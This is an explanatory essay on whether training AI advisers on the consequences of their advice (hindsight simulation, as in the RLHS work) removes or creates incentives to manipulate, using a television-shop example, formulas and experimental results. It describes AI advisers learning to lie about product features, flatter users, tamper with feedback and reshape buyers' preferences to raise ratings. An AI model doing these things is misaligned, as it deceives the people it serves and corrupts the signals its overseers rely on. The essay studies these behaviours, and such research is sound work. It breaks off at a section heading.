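# Whether rewarding AI advice by its real consequences reduces or increases the incentive to manipulate

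## What is in dispute and what the words mean

To train an AI system that gives advice about shopping, money or health, developers use a reward, a number that training pushes the system to increase. They can base it on how good the advice looks to a reader or on how things turn out for the person who follows it. Some researchers argue that judging advice by its consequences removes the reward for flattery and misleading persuasion, because a pleasant falsehood stops scoring well once its results are counted. Others answer that rewarding results trains a world-state optimizer, a system that chooses its outputs for their effect on the state of the world, and that the world includes people's beliefs and choices.

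*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper that proposes training advisers on simulated consequences, gives a small example that illustrates most of the issues. A buyer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the shop's three models has it. The adviser is a chatbot that can see the specifications, which the buyer can't see and has to ask about. If the chatbot says that nothing in the shop has 8K, the buyer goes home without a television. If it says that Option A has 8K, the buyer pays for a set that lacks the one feature they need.

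Liang and colleagues score the result by true utility, meaning how well it meets the person's actual needs, whatever the person says about it. No purchase scores 0 and an unsuitable purchase scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable model divided by the price the buyer paid, so paying $1,250 when a suitable model was available for $1,000 scores 0.8. This shop sells nothing suitable, so the best possible score is the honest adviser's 0.

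### What training on a reward does

In reinforcement learning, the system produces answers, the training process scores each one, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Suppose the adviser at first tells the truth nine times in ten and otherwise falsely claims 8K for Option A. If the false claim scores higher whenever it appears, each update makes it a little more probable, and after enough updates it becomes the usual answer. This can happen without anyone asking for a lie or the adviser planning one.

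Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe this as selection, in which training strengthens whatever patterns inside the model led to high-scoring behaviour. Different patterns could lead to the false claim about 8K. The adviser might pursue high ratings for their own sake. It might have some other long-term goal, and collect high ratings because they help it keep its influence after training. Or it might just have a habit of answering yes when a customer asks about a feature, with no goal behind it. These patterns earn the same ratings as long as they all produce the same sentence in the shop, so training on ratings cannot separate them. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, reserves the term "reward optimizer" for a system that would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without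 getting the reward. By that definition, an adviser can regularly get high ratings by lying and still not be a reward optimizer.

A claim that a reward creates an incentive is about which behaviour scores highest and leaves open what the system wants. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say informally that an incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour raises the reward the system receives during training. A related, more formal concept is the control incentive, which exists if a system could raise its reward by controlling a particular variable. A system may not act on its incentives, because training may stop too early or settle on a lower-scoring strategy, and it cannot reinforce a lie the model never tries. Incentives also depend on how much influence the system has. A false claim about 8K raises an adviser's reward only if somebody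 believes it, so an adviser whom nobody trusts has little to gain from lying.

The complaint about flattery is mainly about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as having three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to fit a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

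The second step needs an assumption about how preferences relate to scores. The usual one is

P(rater prefers *a* to *b*) = σ(β(R(*a*) − R(*b*)))

Here R is the rater's underlying score for an answer, β sets how consistently the rater picks the higher-scoring answer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. If a rater scores the false 8K claim at 5 and the honest answer at 3, and β is 1, the rater will pick the false claim about 88 times in 100, and the reward model learns from those picks.

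RLHF is now only one part of what developers do to a language model after its initial training. Lambert also describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. A program can seldom check advice, so a person, or a model standing in for one, still has to judge it. The three steps of RLHF do not specify when the judge evaluates the advice or what the judge has seen by then. The proposal to reward consequences would change both.

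### Four rewards for the same advice

Immediate approval is the rating a person gives right after reading the advice, before it has had any consequences. Chat products collect it with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had introduced a reward signal based on thumbs data, and that the changes weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. This is the result critics of immediate approval would expect, but the update included several changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data.

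A developer can instead compute the reward from a simulated outcome. A world model simulates what happens after the advice is given, and the rater sees the result before rating. Liang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). They simulate outcomes because letting real people suffer the results of bad advice is costly and ethically awkward. In their training runs, a language model also stands in for the human rater.

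A measured real outcome comes from checking what happened to an actual buyer without asking the buyer's opinion. For example, a technician could compare the delivered television with the original request and apply the 0 and −1 scores from above. The remaining possibility is the buyer's own later rating of the advice, given after living with the television for a month.

The 1-to-5 ratings in this table are invented. Only the 0 and the −1 come from the RLHS scoring.

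| Reward computed from | "Nothing here has 8K" | "Option A has 8K" | Answer it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | 3 | 5 | The lie |
| Rating after a simulated outcome | 3 | 1 | The truth |
| Measured real outcome | 0 | −1 | The truth |
| Buyer's later rating, if the buyer has noticed | 3 | 1 | The truth |
| Buyer's later rating, if the buyer has not | 3 | 5 | The lie |

The honest answer keeps its 3 throughout because a buyer who bought nothing has nothing new to find out.

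The measured outcome and the later rating are different, though they are easy to confuse because both arrive late and concern real events. They can differ when the buyer fails to notice something. From a sofa across the room, a 4K picture may look much like an 8K one, in which case the technician records −1 while the buyer gives a 5. They can also differ when the buyer changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely content. Her later rating would be high, even though a blood test might show poor health. Liang and colleagues report hindsight ratings and true utility as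 separate measures in their own study with human participants.

Measured outcomes also have a weakness, because somebody has to choose what to measure. If a shop counts completed sales as its outcome, a lie that makes the sale scores 1 and a truth that loses it scores 0. "Judge advice by its consequences" could mean using a technician's assessment, the buyer's satisfaction or the shop's sales, and an argument that works for one of these measures may fail for the others.

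### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation here means influencing someone by misleading them or bypassing their informed judgement. It is usually contrasted with honest persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which works only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. The adviser in the shop could argue that 8K makes no visible difference in a small room, give the viewing distances, and leave the buyer to check. That would be persuasion even if it led to a sale, whereas claiming an 8K panel that doesn't exist would be manipulation because it misleads the buyer.

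Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear instead of what the evidence supports. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes it as validating users in ways that reinforce their existing judgements. If the buyer says "Option A looks like an 8K set to me" and the adviser agrees against the evidence, that is sycophancy. An adviser who gives a false opinion to a buyer who has none is manipulative but not sycophantic. The two overlap, since agreeing with a mistake also misleads, but a manipulative adviser can also push people towards choices they had no wish to make.

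Beyond this, the definitions disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the line between manipulation and rational persuasion contentious in practice. Most of the disagreement is over three possible requirements.

One dispute is whether manipulation requires intent. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately bypassing a person's capacity to reason. Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, but they concede that there is no agreed way to measure this. If intent is required, an adviser that says yes out of mindless habit does not manipulate anyone, even though its customers lose just as much money. If intent is not required, the definition also includes accidents.

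Another is covertness. Smith and colleagues require covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also lean towards requiring covertness. They call influence persuasion if people notice and accept it, and coercion if people notice it but do not accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives counterexamples. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, but most people would still call them manipulative. Hidden influence also doesn't require a falsehood. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can mention recent crashes that really happened.

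Akbulut and colleagues consider manipulation always harmful as a process, because it undermines the person's own reasoning, whether or not a bad outcome follows. They point out that Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Manipulating someone into buying one disappointing television probably would not meet that threshold.

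A broad definition of manipulation, which requires neither intent nor a harmful outcome, best suits a question about incentives. A reward model gives the false 8K claim the same score whether the adviser made it deliberately or by mistake, so requiring intent would exclude behaviour that training still reinforces. Requiring a harmful outcome would be worse, because it would exclude every case in which a deceived person ends up better off, and in those cases rewarding good outcomes conflicts with forbidding deception.

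### How a message reaches the reward

An adviser of this kind acts only by sending messages, so it can increase its reward only through messages that change something the reward depends on. In the television shop, a message could change four such things.

- The rater's forecast. Someone who rates the advice at once has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the adviser's own words shape the guess. "Option A has 8K" raises the forecast and the rating along with it. Hindsight simulation aims at this route: the rater sees a result that does not depend on what the adviser claimed about the set, and no longer has to guess.

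- The buyer's choice. Honest advice works this way. "Nothing here has 8K" spares the buyer a −1 by changing what the buyer does. False advice can work this way too. Imagine another shop with two suitable sets, one at $1,000 and one at $2,000, and a buyer who has fallen for the dearer one. An invented story about its breakdowns would lift the true utility score from 0.5 to 1. Simulating the outcome leaves this route open, because the simulated buyer also decides after reading the message.

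- The buyer's preferences. The adviser sells the 4K set and then persuades the buyer, over the following weeks, that 8K was never worth wanting. Measured against the original request the result is still −1, but the buyer's later rating climbs.

- The measurement itself. A message can change the record and leave the facts as they were. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss this under the name of feedback tampering, where a system gets the user to give feedback that raises its reward and does nothing for the user. If the shop counts returned televisions, an adviser that talks an unhappy buyer out of bringing the set back has improved its score, and the buyer still has the wrong television.

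## Why hindsight is meant to remove the reward for flattery

The RLHS paper gives the fullest argument for judging advice by its consequences. Liang and colleagues first posted it in January 2025 and published a version with revised definitions in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. Some of the assumptions are easier to see in the first version.

### From consequences to false optimism

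A sentence about screen resolution helps or harms a buyer only by changing what the buyer does, and then through how the purchase turns out. Liang and colleagues therefore judge helpfulness only by what happens after the conversation ends. On this measure, a pleasant chat has no value and a lie does no harm unless they affect what the buyer does next.

Someone who rates advice on the spot has to guess its consequences. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) describes the same difficulty for people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. The supervisor approves or corrects one action at a time and has to imagine the long-term effects, a task the paper calls demanding and often inaccurate. It is a position paper with no experiment, but the claim is modest.

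The television buyer may have read every word of the conversation and still have to guess how the purchase will turn out. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Leon Lang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a different problem, in which the rater sees only part of what the assistant did and can end up rewarding it for withholding information.

The buyer's guess also depends heavily on the adviser, who supplies most of the evidence for it. Liang and colleagues add that the adviser can influence the rater's emotions as well as beliefs. A cheerful tone may raise the forecast even if the adviser says nothing false.

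Rewarding immediate approval therefore encourages optimism whether or not the facts support it. Liang and colleagues call this positive illusion, where the adviser invents or exaggerates good features and leaves out or plays down bad ones. They see it as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its intended target once someone tries hard to increase it. The false optimism may be harmless if the buyer would have made the same choice anyway, but when it leads to a bad purchase, the rating goes up even though the buyer ends up worse off.

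*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) found that when a product lacked a requested feature, a model falsely claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training on immediate approval and 67.9% after. The model's internal probabilities still distinguished true from false fairly well, so it had mostly stopped reporting information it still had. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames the flattering 2025 update partly on having "focused too much on short-term feedback", and says the company will give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

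The proposed remedy is to give the rater an outcome that the adviser's words did not shape.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues make the argument precise by splitting events into two phases. The buyer and the adviser talk until time *k*. The buyer then acts for *N* further steps, such as paying, unpacking the set and watching it. A trajectory τ records the state of the world, what the buyer sees and what the buyer does at each of these steps. Human utility is the value of a trajectory to the buyer:

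U(τ; θ) = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step *t*, including facts such as the resolution of Option A, and aₜ is the buyer's action. θ stands for the buyer's preferences, and r is how good the step is for a buyer with those preferences. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Liang and colleagues call r a reward, but it is the buyer's reward, and the training process has no direct access to it. They call U the hindsight value of the trajectory, since the buyer could add it up at the end.

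EU(s, z) is the average of U over the trajectories that could follow if the facts are *s* and the buyer leaves the conversation in the state of mind *z*, which includes beliefs and can include mood and attention. The buyer chooses according to *z*, the results depend on *s*, and the buyer sees some of those results and chooses again.

The two values that matter for training are averages of EU over the possible facts:

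Foresight value: F(z) = Σ b(s | z) · EU(s, z), summed over s

Expected hindsight value: H(z) = Σ w(s) · EU(s, z), summed over s

In the foresight value, b(s | z) is the probability that the rater assigns, after the conversation, to the facts being *s*. In the hindsight value, w(s) is the world model's probability for the same facts. EU(s, z) is the same in both lines, so the two values differ only in whether they average it using the rater's probabilities or the world model's.

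The state of mind *z* is the only thing the adviser's messages can change, and it appears twice in the foresight value. It affects EU through the buyer's actions, and it affects the weights through the buyer's beliefs. An adviser can therefore raise F by improving the buyer's decision or by making the same decision look better than it is. In H the weights don't contain *z*, which leaves only the decision. Subtracting one line from the other gives the part of the reward that comes from the rater's misjudgement:

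F(z) − H(z) = Σ (b(s | z) − w(s)) · EU(s, z)

The formulas can share EU because Liang and colleagues treat all uncertainty about future events as uncertainty about some present fact. For example, whether a cheap television will fail in its second year becomes a hidden fact about the set, and the buyer and the world model may disagree about it. In the first version of the paper, which did not use this convention, they computed foresight value from a future the person imagines and hindsight value from the real environment, which they assumed the AI's output does not affect. The later version replaces the real environment with the AI's simulator, which is closer to what happens in training.

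### The television under both values

In the television shop, the uncertain fact is whether Option A has 8K. Suppose Option A is the cheapest set, so buying it would score 1 if it had 8K. It doesn't, so buying it scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. The probabilities below are invented, and discounting makes no difference because the whole result arrives at once.

If the adviser says "Option A has 8K", the buyer becomes 95% sure that it does and buys the set. The foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. If the adviser says "Nothing here has 8K", the buyer leaves without buying, and the value is 0 whatever the facts are. When ratings follow foresight value, the adviser therefore scores 0.90 higher by lying.

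If a world model with access to the specifications supplies the weights instead, it gives zero probability to Option A having 8K, so the lie scores 0 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −1. The honest answer still scores 0, which is now 1 higher than the lie. The buyer hears the same words and makes the same purchase as before, so the 1.90 drop in the lie's score comes entirely from replacing the buyer's belief with the world model's.

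When flattery changes no decision, hindsight removes the reward for it but doesn't penalise it. A buyer who has already bought a set and can't return it might ask whether it was a good choice. Praise raises the buyer's belief that the set is good, which raises the foresight value. The hindsight value is the same whether the adviser praises or criticises the set, because nothing the buyer does depends on the answer. A penalty would arise only if the rater resented the false praise once the set disappointed, and the formula doesn't account for resentment.

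### Keeping the outcome independent of the conversation

All of this depends on w(s) being independent of what the adviser said. When the simulator is a language model, Liang and colleagues suggest achieving this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The simulated customer still has to read the conversation, because the purchase depends on it. The simulator's prompt then has to include what the customer bought, but not why.

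This is also why they think an imperfect simulator will do. Its mistakes don't depend on what the adviser says, so the adviser has no incentive to manipulate them. They say the result depends on which information the simulation uses, so it holds even when the outcomes come from the AI's own world model.

The television example shows how far this reasoning applies. If the simulator assigns probability *p* to Option A having 8K, the expected score for a purchase is p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1), or 2p − 1. The probabilities in this table are also invented.

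| Information the simulator uses | Its probability of 8K | Score if the adviser lies | Score if the adviser is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's specifications | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| General knowledge of televisions | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Mistaken general knowledge | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| General knowledge and the conversation, lie included | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

A simulator with only general knowledge gets the odds wrong, but lying still earns less reward than honesty. If the simulator also reads the conversation, it may treat the adviser's lie as true, as the buyer did, and lying then earns much more. Keeping the simulator independent of the conversation prevents this.

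The row with mistaken general knowledge is a bigger problem for the argument. The simulator there is independent of the conversation, so the adviser can't raise its probability above 0.6. But the lie still scores 0.2 more than the truth, because it leads to a purchase that the simulator wrongly rates as likely to go well. Over many training rounds, an adviser could learn which products the simulator overrates and steer buyers towards them. Independence stops the adviser from creating errors in the simulator, but not from exploiting existing ones. The simulator therefore has to identify the better choice, even if its probabilities are inaccurate, which in this example means keeping *p* below one half. In Liang and colleagues' own marketplace, a smaller and less accurate simulator still led to positive true utility, so its errors were evidently not bad enough to undo the benefit.

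The marketplace also makes it easy to keep the simulated outcome independent of the adviser's wording. The customer can buy A, B, C or nothing, and that choice contains none of the adviser's phrasing. In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues have the system give the customer the true facts about the purchased item. Independence is harder to achieve when someone asks for help with a letter to a landlord and sends the adviser's draft. The simulator then has to read the adviser's own words to predict the landlord's reply, and those words may influence its prediction. The landlord's reply also can't be looked up in a table of product features.

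### The buyer's choice is still open to influence

Hindsight is meant to leave the adviser some influence over the buyer, since an adviser with none would be useless. In their formal model, Liang and colleagues define the AI's goal as influencing the person's internal state so that the person does well over time. They require that this state affect the predicted outcome only through the person's behaviour, a condition that honest advice meets.

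The same formula gives the hindsight reward for a single decision. Let Q(a) be the world model's average score for action *a*, so that in the shop Q(buy A) = −1 and Q(buy nothing) = 0. A message's reward depends only on the choice it produces, so no message can earn more than the largest Q, and every message that leads the buyer to that action earns this maximum. Honesty therefore earns more wherever lies lead to worse choices, as they do when the buyer's preferences are clear and the adviser knows the facts. A truth and a falsehood that lead to the same good purchase earn the same reward, and the falsehood would earn more if it were the only one that led to that purchase.

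The invented story about the more expensive set's breakdowns therefore raises the hindsight value as much as good evidence would. Liang and colleagues don't present this as a defect, because they aim to improve the buyer's results and remove the reward for distorting predictions. Critics of outcome rewards object that an invented story can still be rewarded.

### How the training procedure works

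RLHS applies this argument to the way comparisons are collected. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement, played by a language model, consults chatbots in two shops. After each conversation, it reasons in writing and picks one of the four actions. The world model then shows it how the choice turned out, for instance that the TV it bought lacks 8K. After seeing the outcomes, the customer says which shop gave the better service. Ordinary RLHF in the same setting omits the outcomes, so its customer compares the shops based only on the conversations and purchases.

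Developers can use these comparisons to train a reward model, as in ordinary RLHF, or to train the adviser itself through direct preference optimization. Using a reward model reintroduces forecasting, because the model scores the adviser's text by predicting which answers a customer with hindsight would prefer. It is trained on the preferences of customers who had seen outcomes, so empty promises should be less likely to score well, but its predictions can still be wrong.

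The customer's verdict also differs from H, because Liang and colleagues let the rater consider both the simulated outcome and the earlier conversation. A customer who has just learned that the set is 4K may still remember a charming adviser fondly. Independence protects the outcome the rater sees, but the conversation can still influence how much weight the rater gives that outcome.

How much of the outcome the rater sees also matters. Partial hindsight gives the rater limited information, roughly what a real customer would find out, while oracle hindsight gives the rater all of it. Liang and colleagues use both, and they report a case where partial hindsight fails, which shows the difference.

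The customer in that case wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but can't see the prices. Options A and B both have adjustable racks and cost $950 and $770. Option C costs $584, but the chatbot has no information on whether that model's racks adjust. After training with partial hindsight, the chatbot says that only Option A meets the requirement, and the customer buys it. True utility is 770/950, or about 0.81. An honest answer would have led the customer to Option B, for a score of 1.

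Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, though the statement that only Option A qualifies is false. They say partial hindsight does not show the rater the other products, so it may still encourage the adviser to deceive about prices or hide them. A customer who learns only that the new dishwasher has adjustable racks has no reason to complain. The hindsight value would have included the loss of 0.19, but this rater could not see it. Oracle hindsight is meant to fix this, but it gives the rater information that few real customers ever get.

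### What the theorem adds

Even a good simulation covers only a limited period. A television may last ten years, and a rater who sees only the first month may miss a fault that appears in the third year. The formal results in the paper's appendix concern this time limit.

Lemma 1 compares two advisers, π and π′. Let D be the true difference between the utilities they produce, counting the whole future, and let D_N be the difference after only *N* steps of hindsight. If the benefit r of any single step always lies between r_min and r_max, then

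|D_N − D| ≤ γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

In the proof, the two advisers' results can differ by at most γᵗ(r_max − r_min) at each step *t* that the cut-off omits. This maximum shrinks by a factor of γ with each step, so summing it from step N + 1 onwards as a geometric series gives the right-hand side.

Theorem 1 applies the same bound to a rater's choices. It assumes the same preference rule as ordinary RLHF, under which the rater's errors are random. Let R(o) and R(o′) be the full returns of two records *o* and *o′* that start from the same information, and let ε be the right-hand side of the lemma. The probability that the rater prefers *o* after *N* steps of hindsight then lies between

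σ(β(R(o) − R(o′) − ε)) and σ(β(R(o) − R(o′) + ε))

As *N* grows, ε shrinks towards 0, and the rater's choices approach those of a rater who could see the whole future. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9 and a benefit range of 1. Its last column also uses a β of 1 and a true advantage of 2 for the better record, so a rater who saw the whole future would pick that record about 88% of the time.

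| Steps of hindsight (N) | Error bound (ε) | Chance that the rater picks the better record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | Between 0.1% and almost 100% |
| 20 | 1.09 | Between 71% and 96% |
| 50 | 0.046 | Between 87.6% and 88.6% |

With no hindsight the bound is almost useless, since it is 9 when the largest possible difference is 10. After 50 steps it falls to 0.046, and the cut-off hardly matters. How quickly the bound shrinks depends on the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, the bound is still about 60 after 50 steps and takes about 760 steps to reach 0.046. Advice about a pension, where most of the benefit arrives decades later, needs a far longer simulation than advice about a television.

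The theorem thus proves that ignoring the distant future makes little difference if the simulation runs long enough. RLHS is motivated by a different concern, that an adviser rewarded for immediate approval can distort the rater's forecast, and neither the lemma nor the theorem includes a forecast. Liang and colleagues describe ordinary RLHF as the case N = 0, but a rater in the theorem with N = 0 ignores the future altogether, whereas the buyer in the shop considers the future and misjudges it because of what the adviser said. The support for the claim about distortion comes from comparing F with H and from the experiments.

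The theorem also assumes that raters judge soundly what they have seen. In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues state that they treat preferences as constant and assume that people can accurately estimate the benefits they have received so far. If the adviser can change what the buyer wants, θ is no longer fixed and "the higher return" has no single meaning. The rater's mistakes also have to be random. If charm instead adds a fixed amount *c* to the score of the worse record, the probability of picking the better one becomes roughly σ(β(R(o) − R(o′) − c)) once ε is negligible. With the true advantage still at 2 and *c* at 3, the rater picks the better record only 27% of the time, and more hindsight doesn't help because *c* doesn't shrink as *N* grows.

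Simulating the future adds another error that the bound doesn't include. If the simulator's estimate of the difference between two advisers is off by δ, the total error can be as large as ε + δ. Lengthening the simulation reduces ε but adds steps where errors can occur, so the longest simulation isn't necessarily the best.

Real conversations give some reason to doubt that people always read outcomes correctly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality was rare, at 0.076% of conversations, and the most common mechanism in moderate and severe cases was validating what the user already believed. In one group of severe cases, users believed that people were persecuting them, and the chatbot agreed. They came to treat even technical glitches and coincidences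 of timing as proof, so no event could contradict their explanations. If a user like this rated advice after seeing what happened next, they would take the outcome as more evidence for the false belief, and could still give a high rating to the adviser that had encouraged it.

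## Experiments comparing immediate and hindsight feedback

Liang and colleagues tested their argument by training the same language models on both kinds of comparison, those made before the simulated customer sees the outcome and those made afterwards. If the argument is right, training on immediate feedback should raise ratings but leave the customer worse off, and training on hindsight feedback should make the adviser more honest.

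Liang and colleagues built three settings: a marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each conversation, the adviser could see the prices and eight features of three options, while the customer had to ask about the features. The adviser's information left some features unspecified, so it might not know, for example, whether a particular television played 3D films. The researchers also varied whether customers could see the prices and whether they wanted the cheapest suitable option.

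For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and generated 1,200 examples for testing. The advisers were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, open-weight models with about seven and eight billion parameters. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, rated the service and simulated the outcomes.

The experiments used two main training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the adviser to favour the preferred answer in each stored pair. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a reward model, as in ordinary RLHF, to score new answers that the adviser writes during training.

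### Higher ratings and worse purchases

The table gives the marketplace results for Llama-2-7B. The ratings, originally from 1 to 5, are rescaled to between −1 and 1, the same scale as true utility.

| Feedback used in training | Method | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
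| Partial hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the adviser's own model | PPO | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Advisers trained on immediate feedback got almost perfect ratings, but their customers' average utility was −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, so at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Satisfaction rose during training while utility fell.

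PPO did more harm than DPO under immediate feedback, and the difference was statistically significant. A likely reason is that PPO lets the adviser try new answers and keep those the reward model overrates, whereas DPO learns only from answers already in the data. That would fit Goodhart's law, since the method that optimizes the rating harder does more damage to what the rating was meant to measure.

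Partial hindsight made utility positive under both methods. Ratings fell to between 3.7 and 3.8 on the original scale, as one would expect if honest advice sometimes leads customers to buy nothing. Even a perfect adviser's utility would average less than 1, because it scores 0 whenever the shop has nothing suitable. But an average of 0.18 could still include failures like the dishwasher sale, where the adviser steered the customer to the more expensive of two suitable models.

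When the adviser's own weaker model simulated the outcomes, utility was 0.12, a third lower than with the larger simulator but far above the −0.71 from PPO with immediate feedback. This fits the claim that a simulator doesn't need to be very accurate to be useful.

In one of the published conversations, a customer wants the cheapest television that plays 3D films. Option A ($1,807) and Option B ($1,475) do, but the adviser has no information on whether Option C ($953) does. The Llama-3-8B adviser trained on immediate feedback says that all three play 3D films, and the customer buys Option C. The one trained on partial hindsight says that Option C's 3D capability is not specified and recommends Option B.

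With Llama-3-8B, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings, while hindsight feedback raised utility. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to shopping, although all three settings have three options, eight features and a fixed requirement. Liang and colleagues report an increase in false product claims in *Machine Bullshit*, but this isn't independent confirmation because they measured it on the RLHF-trained models from this experiment.

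### The study with human participants

A simulated customer may not react as a person would. Liang and colleagues checked this with ten scenarios from their training data, asking 30 people in each to deal with two shops and say which they preferred. The majority agreed with Llama-3.1-70B in all ten, and the model's purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and even if the true rate of agreement were 80%, all ten would match about one time in nine. Their description of the check also doesn't mention showing anyone an outcome, so it supports the simulated immediate ratings better than the simulated hindsight ones.

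The main human study had 200 participants in the United States and used ten scenarios from the test set. In each scenario, ten people consulted a Llama-3-8B adviser trained on immediate feedback and ten consulted one trained on partial hindsight, both trained with DPO. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature, ask about the price or make a decision. The adviser answered with replies the researchers had generated in advance.

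Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy a product. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while people who had bought nothing learned nothing new. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which determined the regret rate.

| Measure | Adviser trained on immediate feedback | Adviser trained on partial hindsight |
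|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two advisers' immediate ratings were almost equal, so a developer who had only those ratings would see no reason to prefer either one. After people read a sentence about whether the product met the requirement, the ratings differed by more than a point. Immediate ratings had no detectable relationship with true utility when people used the adviser trained on immediate feedback. With the other adviser, people who were more satisfied at first tended to have made better purchases.

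The statistical tests for these differences give very small p-values, but they count every participant as a separate observation. Participants in the same scenario read answers from the same prepared set, so the study sampled the advisers' behaviour in only ten situations. It is therefore better evidence of how people react to discovering a bad purchase than of how often each adviser causes one. Participants also didn't spend their own money or live with the television. The session took about five minutes, and hindsight meant being told a fact that some real buyers would never find out.

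### Effects outside the shop

Liang and colleagues then tested Llama-3-8B advisers, trained only on the marketplace, on tasks unrelated to shopping. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, the adviser trained with hindsight feedback was more accurate than the one trained with immediate feedback. The table shows some of the other results, from the HaluEval and TrustLLM benchmarks.

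| Test | Before training | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting invented content in answers (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Spotting invented content in summaries (higher is better) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Avoiding invented content, average of four tasks (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Changing answers to suit the user's preferences (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
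| Refusing to reveal private email addresses (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Hindsight feedback did better on every row of the table, which suggests that the training changed more than how the model describes televisions. The effect on sycophancy is slight, however. The model trained with hindsight still changed its answers about as often as it had before training, and the table gives no margins of error. Honesty doesn't easily explain the privacy result, since refusing to give out an email address is a different skill from telling the truth about a product. Training that rewards admitting when a feature is unspecified may have made the model more cautious in general.

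### What the shop could not test

The hindsight that raters saw was close to the score researchers later used to judge success. A simulated customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement, and true utility depends mainly on the same fact, so training on one was likely to improve the other. The experiment gives better evidence that a language model can make this improvement by becoming more truthful, even with a rough simulator.

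The experimenters also gave each customer an absolute requirement that the adviser couldn't change. The final score came from a fixed rule comparing the purchase with the product information, so the adviser couldn't affect the measurement either. The design therefore tested whether hindsight feedback reduces false expectations and bad purchases, but not whether an adviser could earn a better rating by changing the customer's values or the record of what happened.

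The exchanges were short, and the human participants had at most two rounds of questions. An adviser therefore had no time to build trust, make someone dependent on it or gradually change their opinions over several weeks. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture longer, multi-stage processes, and that people can value the same outcome differently. Each customer also had one clear requirement, so an adviser that knew the facts could always get the best result by telling the truth. This means the simulated shop can't show how hindsight feedback affects advice when a lie would help the buyer.

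Finally, the advisers were small models, and the simulator was always at least as capable as the adviser. A strong adviser trained against a weaker simulator would be more likely to find products the simulator overrates. The experiments don't cover that case, though a developer training its best model might have only a weaker simulator to use.

### Approval without correct answers

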